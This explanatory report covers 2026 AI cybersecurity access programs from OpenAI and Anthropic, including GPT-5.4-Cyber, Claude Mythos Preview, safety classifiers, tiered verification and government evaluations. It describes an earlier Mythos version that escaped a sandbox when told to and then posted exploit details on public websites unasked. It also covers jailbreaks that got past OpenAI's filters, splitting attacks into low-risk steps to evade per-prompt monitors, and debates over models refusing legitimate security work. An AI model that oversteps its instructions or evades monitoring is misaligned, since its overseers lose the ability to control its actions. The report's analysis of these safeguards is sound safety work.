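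The company also announced $10 million in API credits, which pay for using its models through other software. OpenAI distributed the credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, inviting applications from teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and named recipients in April. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have let customers automate the model's use at scale. The credits therefore could not at first pay for full use of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that had prompted the grants.

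### What changed with GPT-5.4

Users soon complained about rerouting. In a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer described noticing on February 12 that the model had become slower and felt different. The customer's logs showed that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. The customer said the problem returned even after verification. On OpenAI's developer forum, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted the company's plan to notify rerouted users and give them a link to TAC.

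Some of the flags apparently came from a bug, and a few complaints aren't enough to estimate how many people lost access to the better model. But the complaints do show a weakness in the design, because the switch could affect all of a flagged user's work, including code unrelated to security, and a user who didn't know about it would have no reason to appeal or verify.

OpenAI dropped this kind of rerouting with GPT-5.4 in March. OpenAI explained that it would no longer switch users to a weaker model over cyber use, and would combine blocks on individual messages with measures against accounts. What a user experienced now depended on whether OpenAI kept their data:

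- For customers with Zero Data Retention (ZDR) who had not joined TAC, classifiers blocked messages that they judged to be high-risk cyber content.
- For customers without ZDR, OpenAI continued to monitor use and act against malicious users afterward.

OpenAI limited manual account reviews to services without ZDR. A bank's security team using ZDR therefore had a strong reason to join TAC, since otherwise the classifiers might block its work message by message.

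OpenAI called the blocks "asynchronous", meaning the check runs alongside the model's response and may not finish before the response begins. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for API customers in late 2026, explains that an error may therefore arrive partway through an answer. By then OpenAI could also temporarily suspend access once suspicious activity passed a threshold, and the suspension could cover a customer's entire organization if the customer had not labeled its end users individually. OpenAI still warned that the checks might occasionally flag legitimate research.

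OpenAI later brought back weaker models as a visible option. According to its help page, users of some GPT-5.6 models may see a notice that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take time, and that they can retry with a faster but possibly less capable model.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 with new methods to discourage needless refusals and answers overloaded with warnings. In OpenAI's cyber safety tests, 97.8% of the model's responses to difficult examples from real use were "not unsafe", up from 96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On synthetic examples, the share fell from 99.3% to 98.7%. These scores show that the model did not become much less safe, but they don't measure whether it became more helpful, because a refusal to answer a harmless question also counts as "not unsafe".

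*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark from November, measures both kinds of error: too much help with risky requests and too little with defensive ones. It separates security analysis, proofs of concept and the execution of exploits, and scores how much a response would reduce the work left for someone who wanted to misuse it. OpenAI's published cyber safety scores for GPT-5.4 did not allow a comparison of the two errors.

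### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, testers including the UK government's AI Security Institute got past the filters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still found that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

OpenAI gave three main reasons. New jailbreaks that worked across many requests would be hard to find. People who found one would still face monitoring and action against their accounts. If a jailbreak became public, OpenAI expected to learn of it and fix the gap quickly, partly through its bug bounty program, which pays people who report weaknesses.

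The argument is stronger for long campaigns than for single requests. OpenAI was mainly trying to prevent sustained operations, which would give the monitor many chances to detect them. If it missed 22% of risky prompts and each miss were independent, it would miss three in a row only about 1% of the time. But the misses may not be independent, because a jailbreak that works on one prompt may work on the next. A long campaign would then be little easier to detect than a short one.

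OpenAI also acknowledged that false alarms weaken the second reason. False alarms create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem for its reviewers and can delay them in finding a real attacker. TAC might reduce that burden if verified defenders need less scrutiny, although OpenAI continued to monitor them.

An attacker could also avoid high-risk requests by dividing a campaign into many small steps that each look low-risk, a possibility OpenAI called "under-studied". Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, as evidence that requests which contribute little individually can add up to a serious attack, and they conclude that judging prompts one at a time is not enough. The February identity requirement did little to reduce this risk because it applied to people who often made high-risk requests and left low-risk help available without verification.

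## April 7, 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations

While OpenAI was running its TAC pilot, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would decide not to release to the public. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the model's security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

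According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not taken this precaution with earlier models. It decided to limit access after tests showed how well the model could hack. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require the restriction.

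### Thousands of reported flaws

Anthropic announced on April 7 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report with a proof of concept. The researchers ran many copies of the model, each on a different file to avoid duplicate findings, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

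One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical, because they thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

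Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the remaining reports included more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the contractors, so the 198 reports may not be typical of the rest.

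### The larger change was in writing exploits

Anthropic compared how well Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. It gave the models 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked them to turn a crash into an exploit that would run an attacker's code. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

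The test left out some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox that contains an attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer. Nearly all the successful runs also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, it gained full control of ten fully patched targets, compared with none for Opus 4.6.

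The model also reduced the expertise an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, supports the claim about exploits. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

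The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was also paying for a lot of extra searching at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE found that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

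Mythos Preview reported one low-severity flaw and four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools, but curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity.

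### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic restricted access mainly because the skills defenders wanted would also speed up attacks. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the organizations behind the most important software to fix its flaws first.

Carlini and colleagues compare the situation with the arrival of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws too, but they became a standard part of defense. The researchers expect AI to benefit defenders more in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain the advantage at first if developers release models carelessly.

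This argument depends mostly on the model's ability to develop exploits. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues named that ability in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release. They had worried most that the model could combine separate steps into a complete attack. Stanislav Fort, the head of AISLE, told Axios that restricting a model makes "more sense" if the concern is new exploits rather than finding bugs. If attackers can already find flaws with public models, withholding Mythos Preview won't stop them, but it may slow their efforts to turn those flaws into attacks.

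Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted for a general release. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model, and said its eventual goal was to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview at scale.

The Anthropic system card describes another kind of risk, seen in a test where a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from an isolated computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic nevertheless said it restricted access largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills.

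### Who joined Project Glasswing, and on what terms

Nine of the eleven outside launch partners were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic listed itself as the twelfth partner. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, which it did not name in the announcement.

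The total was therefore more than 50, but press reports often gave only part of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* put the number at "just 11 organisations", which matches the number of named partners. Axios wrote that about 40 had access, close to the number of unnamed organizations.

Anthropic chose the members itself. It described the additional organizations as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", but its announcement gave no criteria that applicants could meet to join. The exception was open-source maintainers, who could apply through a separate program, Claude for Open Source. A small organization that only uses critical software, such as a regional hospital, had no obvious way to get access. The argument over this kind of selection grew during April and May.

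Members received:

- access to Mythos Preview for searching their own software and open-source software for flaws, testing binaries without source code, securing devices and running penetration tests
- a share of up to $100 million in usage credits, ten times what OpenAI had committed in February
- the option to keep using the model after the credits ran out, for $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes)

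Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

In return, members had to use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. They were also to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days, by July 6, what it had learned.

Members faced fewer interruptions than OpenAI's ordinary users. Anthropic's monitors sorted cyber activity into prohibited uses, such as making computer worms; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits; and ordinary dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities. The monitors did not block anything, because Anthropic had already vetted the members. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most high-risk dual use. Both companies removed obstacles for people they trusted, but Anthropic began with organizations it had picked, while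 OpenAI let individuals verify themselves.

### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's hardest relevant test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. It has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and each step depends on earlier ones. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

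AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most $12,500 at Anthropic's later prices. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview finished roughly 220 steps across ten attempts, 96 of them in its three complete runs. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged. Mythos Preview often got stuck too, but it sometimes got past the obstacles that had stopped every earlier model. Ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would do so; the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

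The simulation was also easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. It had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

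The model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test separate skills. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It failed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

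AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing members received the newer version, so AISI's first results understated the capabilities available to them.

### How far OpenAI was responding

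GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared a week after Mythos Preview, and many observers saw it as a reply. Willison called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", although he wrote that he had missed TAC's February launch.

OpenAI planned its program before Anthropic's announcement. On December 10, 2025, it wrote that it would "soon introduce a trusted access program" with different levels of access for defenders, but it was still deciding which capabilities to restrict. The pilot followed in February, so by April OpenAI already had an identity check and an invitation-only route to more permissive models.

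Evidence also suggests that the new model was nearly ready. On April 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was "finalizing" a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. The report relied on one unnamed source, and Axios corrected its first version, which wrongly described the plan as a staggered release of OpenAI's next general model. Quartz's article on the product relied on Axios, so it is not separate confirmation. When GPT-5.4-Cyber came out, Axios identified it as the product in its earlier report.

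OpenAI probably did not conceive, train and test a model in the two days between Anthropic's announcement and that report. It may have known about Mythos Preview earlier, since some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks, but none of these reports shows that it did. OpenAI gave a different reason for the launch, saying it was preparing for its own more capable models over the next few months. GPT-5.5 followed about nine days later.

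The evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic is stronger for the date and presentation of the launch. On April 9, Axios had described a release to a few partners. On April 14, OpenAI led with the much larger expansion of TAC, although GPT-5.4-Cyber still went to a limited group. OpenAI's post did not mention Anthropic, but said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Both remarks read like criticism of Project Glasswing, but OpenAI had already favored self-service identity checks in February, before Project Glasswing existed.

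OpenAI had probably already planned the program and the model, and Anthropic's announcement probably influenced when and how OpenAI presented them. No public document shows whether OpenAI moved the date or enlarged the program because of Mythos Preview. By June the two companies' approaches had become more similar. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both as adopting selective access and Anthropic as preparing its own program.

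## April 14, 2026: what GPT-5.4-Cyber is and what it does that GPT-5.4 does not

OpenAI said that fine-tuning had made GPT-5.4 less likely to refuse legitimate security work and had given it new abilities for advanced defensive work. Binary reverse engineering was the only new ability OpenAI named.

Axios reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier GPT models sometimes refused dual-use requests. The first change addressed that complaint. The second change is harder to determine, because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it.

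### Judging a program without its source code

Suppose a hospital wants to buy the file-sharing program with the missing check and let outside clinics connect to it. The vendor says the program is secure but won't hand over the source code, so the hospital's security analyst has only the binary. Analysts are often in this position. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) reports that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that don't release source code.

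The binary is a long series of bytes, some of which are instructions for the processor and others data such as error messages. A disassembler translates the instructions into short readable commands, such as "copy this value", "compare these two" and "jump elsewhere if they match". One line of source code may become dozens of these commands, so the result is accurate but very hard to follow.

The analyst next tries to recover the program's functions, the blocks into which programmers divide their code. A decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, estimates where each function begins and ends and translates it into approximate source code. Vendors often remove the original function names before shipping, so the analyst has to work out what each function does from clues. For example, a function that contains the message "file not found" and uses the operating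 system to open a file probably handles downloads.

After finding that function, the analyst traces a file name from where it arrives over the network to where the program opens the file. One comparison rejects empty names and another rejects very long ones, but none rejects an instruction to go up one folder. Nothing in the code marks a missing check, so the analyst also has to confirm that no other part of the program removes that instruction before the file is opened.

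To confirm the flaw, the analyst tries a proof of concept on an isolated computer. The analyst then reports the program's version, the function's location, the conditions an attacker would need, the test evidence and a temporary remedy, such as blocking outside connections until the vendor has a patch.

An AI agent can use the same disassemblers and decompilers as a person, and it faces some of the same obstacles, though to different degrees. In tests by Spence and colleagues, removing the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% but did not lower the score of the strongest. Some vendors and most malware makers also encrypt or disguise their code. These protections cut the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model from July, from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6.

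Every step before the report to the vendor would look the same if an attacker were doing it, so a cautious model might refuse to search for the missing check or to run the test that confirms it is missing.

### Willingness and skill

A defender benefits only if the model both accepts a request and completes it correctly. If it attempts a share *w* of requests and succeeds in a share *s* of those attempts, the share of requests that end well is

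*w* × *s*

Fine-tuning can raise the share of tasks for which a model produces a gradable result or the share of those it solves, and the overall solve rate doesn't show which one changed. For example, Spence and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model of September, 262 binaries to reverse engineer with its public safeguards on. It produced a gradable result for 181 of them (69%) and fully solved 149 of those (82%), or 57% of all 262. Most of the shortfall came from refusals, which didn't track danger in any obvious way. Astra produced gradable results for most of the simulated malware but for none of the games, which were dungeon crawlers with hidden features to find.

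OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Tests of related models give some idea of what the fine-tuning could have changed.

Ordinary GPT-5.4 could already do some binary reverse engineering, and it rarely refused. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 432 puzzles built from 48 encryption methods. Each puzzle is a program that uses a hidden key to encrypt the user's input, then compares the result with a stored value. The model received the binary and Ghidra's reconstruction of it. It had to identify the encryption method, recover the key, rewrite the program's behavior in Python and find the input the program accepts. Each of the four tasks was worth 25 points, and the best of three attempts counted.

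GPT-5.4 scored 64.03 out of 100, the highest of eight models, and found the accepted input for 59% of the puzzles. It refused 9 of 1,041 attempts (0.86%). A team of three human experts scored 92.19. The experts worked only on the hardest version of each puzzle, while GPT-5.4's score includes easier versions, so the gap on identical puzzles is probably wider. The experts had two hours per puzzle and could look things up online.

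Better tools also helped. On a particularly hard subset, GPT-5.4 found the accepted input in 39.6% of puzzles with the researchers' own software and in 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An organization that saw better results after moving to GPT-5.4-Cyber would therefore need to check whether its tools had also changed.

These puzzles are small, averaging about 526 lines of code, and success on small programs is weak evidence of success on large ones. In *CrackMeBench* (2026), each program checks a password or serial number, and the model has to find one that the program accepts. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next general-purpose model, solved 11 of the 12 tasks, whose programs average 36 lines. The programs that Spence and colleagues wrote average nearly 17,000 lines, and GPT-5.5 fully solved 10 of the 262 binaries. All of its runs on them produced gradable results, so refusals don't explain the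 low score.

GPT-5.4 would probably have struggled with programs of that size too, though Spence and colleagues did not test it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model's performance fell in long scenarios that required consistent reasoning. The hospital's analyst could have used GPT-5.4 to explain single functions, but would have been unwise to rely on its assessment of the whole program. It is unknown whether GPT-5.4-Cyber was any better at analyzing large programs.

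The closest thing to a direct test of fine-tuning is a comparison of two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Spence and colleagues report internal runs of both with the cyber safeguards off, which allows a comparison of skill alone. Each model attempted each binary four times.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, attempts fully solved | GPT-5.6-Cyber, attempts fully solved | Sol, tokens written per attempt | Cyber, tokens written per attempt |
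|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5.8% | 10.5% | 28,900 | 64,500 |
| High | 16.7% | 23.1% | 70,900 | 127,700 |
| Extra high | 41.2% | 43.4% | 143,300 | 211,100 |
| Maximum | 55.8% | 56.8% | 241,500 | 342,600 |

Sol and the Cyber model were nearly equal at maximum effort. The Cyber model did better at lower effort settings, but it also wrote about twice as much. Sol at high effort solved more than the Cyber model at medium effort while writing roughly the same amount, so the Cyber model's lead at lower settings probably comes from working longer rather than from greater skill.

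For that pair, fine-tuning seems to have added little skill in reverse engineering, which fits OpenAI's description of the first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview as mainly more permissive. This evidence isn't conclusive for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI may have trained differently. But given GPT-5.4's existing ability, fine-tuning more likely made the model mainly more willing to help than more skilled. That could still matter a great deal to a penetration tester whose requests GPT-5.4 often declined.

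### Three ways to use GPT-5.4

After April 14, a user could have one of three kinds of access. In the table, "Not specified" means OpenAI gave no detail on that point at launch.

| | GPT-5.4 for everyone | GPT-5.4 with TAC | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with access to GPT-5.4 | Approved individuals and teams | Vetted customers in the highest tiers |
| Trained refusals | Standard | Not specified | Fewer for legitimate security work |
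| Outside safeguards | Standard | Fewer interruptions of dual-use work | Not specified |
| Security work that OpenAI named | Not specified | Security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research | Advanced defensive work, including binary reverse engineering |
| Writing exploits and running them | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Zero Data Retention | Available, with blocks on high-risk cyber messages | Not specified | Possibly limited |
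| Test scores | Published in March | No separate scores | None published |

The gap in the exploits row is the most serious for prospective users, because a team deciding whether to apply for the higher tier would want to know what it would gain by going through the extra checks. OpenAI provided such a comparison only in May, for GPT-5.5, using the React flaw as an example.

OpenAI was also inconsistent about which model was meant for reverse engineering. In May, it listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks that TAC made easier on the general-purpose GPT-5.5. A help page from June put reverse engineering among the higher-risk work that might call for GPT-5.5-Cyber, but assigned malware analysis, which depends on reverse engineering, to GPT-5.5 with TAC. Reverse engineering, which had distinguished GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, was therefore not exclusive to the Cyber models for long, if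 it ever had been.

OpenAI later warned users approved for TAC that they might still encounter both system blocks and refusals by the model itself.

### What OpenAI did not publish

The announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber contains no benchmark scores, refusal rates, price or number of users, and it doesn't describe the training examples or list the monitors that remained on. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or an addendum for the model later, though it released GPT-6 Cyber with a system card in November.

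The March system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking is only a partial guide to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its safety results measure how well the model handles harmful requests, and OpenAI changed that behavior in GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its skill scores are a better guide because OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, but they don't measure what the fine-tuning added. The hacking-puzzle scores in SiliconANGLE's launch article are for OpenAI's 2025 models, not GPT-5.4-Cyber.

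The Decoder reported that a few hundred users would get access first. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.4-Cyber*, an entry in a third-party model directory, gives no price and lists the model as retired on October 1, 2026. That date would fit OpenAI's move to newer Cyber models, but a directory entry is weak evidence for the retirement date.

No participant appears to have published measurements from its own use, such as how many of its requests GPT-5.4 refused but GPT-5.4-Cyber completed. OpenAI's May post quotes executives from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, but they discuss GPT-5.5 or AI models in general and give no figures. Even a small test would have helped. For example, a security firm could have given both models the same hundred authorized tasks and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

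### Codex Security

The one large result in the April announcement was for Codex Security, a separate product that watches a software project's source code for flaws. OpenAI credited it with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Codex Security had entered private beta about six months before the announcement, and OpenAI had opened it more widely as a research preview earlier in 2026. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out the day OpenAI announced the figure, so it can't have been responsible for those fixes.

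Codex Security first builds a threat model of the project, which describes what an attacker might want and where they could get in. It then explores realistic routes of attack, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. Codex Security is a fixed procedure built around a model, whereas GPT-5.4-Cyber is a model that a security specialist directs. In the hospital's case, the vendor could have used Codex Security to catch the missing check before selling the program, but the hospital couldn't because it doesn't have the source code.

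A count of fixed flaws means more than a count of reported ones, because someone took each finding seriously enough to change the code. But "contributed to" is a loose standard, and OpenAI did not say how many of the flaws Codex Security found first, how many of its reports were wrong or how many projects the fixes came from. It did say that Codex for Open Source, a related free scanning program, had reached more than 1,000 projects.

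### Why the permissive model needed tighter control

OpenAI argued that the kind of safeguards already in use reduced cyber risk enough to release its current models broadly. It expected "versions of these safeguards" to be enough for more powerful models coming soon. It said that models it had deliberately made more permissive, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, needed a more restricted release and further controls. It expected to need more extensive defenses in the longer term.

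For the general models, this argument holds only if attackers seldom get past the refusals and monitors, and if what they do obtain is of limited use. The second condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. Suppose safeguards let through one dangerous request in 100, and a new model succeeds at such requests twice as often as the old one. The safeguards would then have to let through only one in 200 to keep the number of successful misuses the same. Unchanged safeguards would not be enough, so the argument depends heavily on "versions" including stronger ones. OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.5 as its strongest to date, which fits the plan but doesn't show that they were strong enough.

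GPT-5.4-Cyber is trained to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.4, so it is more useful to an attacker who gains access. OpenAI must therefore rely more on admitting the right people, protecting their accounts from theft and noticing when someone goes beyond authorized work. The need to notice misuse explains the possible limits on Zero Data Retention.

Restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber also protects people only from misuse that GPT-5.4 would have refused to assist, which is very little for small reverse engineering tasks. GPT-5.4's refusal rate was under 1% on the puzzles used by Chen and colleagues, who interpret this as a sign that its safeguards were inadequate. But the puzzles resemble training exercises, and refusing them would also deny help to students and malware analysts. Either way, an attacker who wanted help with a small binary in April did not need GPT-5.4-Cyber. The restriction was more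 useful for tasks such as building exploit chains, which OpenAI's general models refused more often.

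## April 14, 2026: how users are verified and sorted into tiers

To decide who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI kept the two ways to join TAC that it had introduced in February and added higher tiers that required another application.

### Three kinds of application

A freelance penetration tester would apply as an individual by signing in to ChatGPT, opening the program's page and submitting a photo of a government ID. Persona, an identity verification company, processes the photo, and OpenAI approves or rejects the account. An approved tester gets fewer interruptions on existing models but does not get access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

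A hospital's security team would apply as an organization. 9to5Mac reported that enterprises could request access for a team through their OpenAI representative. According to OpenAI's later guidance, the company may vet such a customer as a whole instead of checking each employee's ID. The hospital then has to limit access to the right staff, which it can do better than OpenAI. In April, a small company without a representative had no obvious way to apply for its team. By August, organizations could apply inside OpenAI's products, but an administrator had to submit the application.

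Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber required a second application. Customers already in TAC could "express interest" in the higher tiers if they were willing to authenticate themselves further as cyber defenders. Willison noted that they did this through a Google Form. Axios reported that OpenAI expected onboarding to take time while it reviewed applicants, and that it was not yet offering the model to US government agencies on launch day.

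OpenAI did not say how many tiers there were, what they were called, how long a review would take or what would prove that someone was a defender. The freelancer could not tell whether a professional certificate, a record of reported flaws or a letter from a client would help.

OpenAI's June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, gave more detail, though by then it covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Reviewers might ask about an applicant's organization, its security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the OpenAI workspace it would use. OpenAI weighed identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Approval was not automatic, and buying a contract did not guarantee access to the Cyber model.

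An applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem has little to do with trustworthiness. Selecting for it favors a company whose product protects millions of computers over a freelancer with five clients, even if both are equally honest. In April, OpenAI had promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, but two reviewers could easily disagree about how much an applicant would help the ecosystem. The criterion may still be a sensible way to ration a scarce model.

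### Risk and trust signals

OpenAI based the tiers on the idea that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user can be trusted and the level of access. For its riskier capabilities, OpenAI wanted stronger verification, clearer signs of intent and a better view of how people used the model.

OpenAI gave no formula, but its reasoning resembles a simple product:

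expected harm = chance that the user means harm × chance that the misuse goes unstopped × damage the model makes possible

A more permissive model raises the last factor. To keep the product from rising, OpenAI has to admit people less likely to mean harm, or get better at catching those who do. Suppose an anonymous user and a verified penetration tester both ask for an exploit for the file-sharing program. They would get the same exploit, but the tester is less likely to misuse it, and OpenAI knows whom to investigate if that happens.

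A trust signal is any evidence about a user or account, apart from the wording of a request, that makes legitimate use seem more or less likely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists the signals OpenAI named for individuals: a government ID, know-your-customer checks and device health, which usually means whether a computer or phone is up to date and free of tampering. The questions on the June help page serve a similar purpose for organizations. After admission, OpenAI also considers how an account behaves.

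OpenAI wrote in May that expanding access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An ID check helps establish who the user is. An applicant's description of planned work gives some information about targets and authorization, but it is self-reported and can't cover every server the applicant will test over the next year.

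OpenAI leaves much of that checking to its customers. It explains in its developer guide that trusted access does not set the limits of a particular job. It advises customers whose software can take sensitive actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope, block unauthorized ones and have a person approve those that are unclear or risky. A dishonest user could ignore these steps, which a careful security firm would take anyway.

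### Why Zero Data Retention conflicts with permissive access

If OpenAI can't verify authorization in advance, it needs to notice misuse afterward, which is harder under Zero Data Retention (ZDR). In April, OpenAI warned of limits on "no-visibility uses" of its permissive models but didn't say whether customers would have to give up ZDR entirely.

OpenAI was particularly concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform. It gave three reasons:

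- It may not know the user, because it sees the platform's account and not the analyst who typed the request.
- It may not know the environment, such as whether the target is a test computer or a live server.
- It may not know the purpose, because the platform may pass on only part of the conversation.

These limits are a problem for security firms. A hospital, for example, might hire a firm to test its file-sharing server. The firm's prompts would contain the server's address, details of the hospital's network and a description of an unfixed flaw. Anyone who obtained those prompts could use them to break into the hospital's systems, so the contract may forbid the firm from leaving such information with outsiders.

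The firm could ask the hospital to let OpenAI keep the data, but a firm with 20 clients would need 20 agreements, and some clients would refuse. It could remove names and addresses from its prompts, but that takes time and may remove details the model needs. Or it could keep ZDR, use GPT-5.4 through TAC and accept that the model will refuse more of its requests. The firms with the strictest duties to their clients would find GPT-5.4-Cyber hardest to use. OpenAI acknowledged in August that retention requirements conflict with many organizations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

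Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep data for 30 days if they used its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI instead developed Private Safety Processing, which automatically searches for patterns across requests. This option did not exist when GPT-5.4-Cyber came out, but by November customers had to set it up to use GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR.

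OpenAI's rules on other companies' platforms also became clearer by June. Approved organizations could not resell access, build it into a product or extend it to their customers. They also had to reserve a workspace for internal security work. A consultancy could use the models to test a hospital's server with the hospital's explicit permission, but it could not give the hospital a login.

### A verified user can still mean harm

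In February, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it did not expect its vetting to be "100% effective" and saw a "non-zero chance" that a bad actor would get trusted access. Identity checks can let in a criminal with a genuine passport, or an honest employee who later decides to steal.

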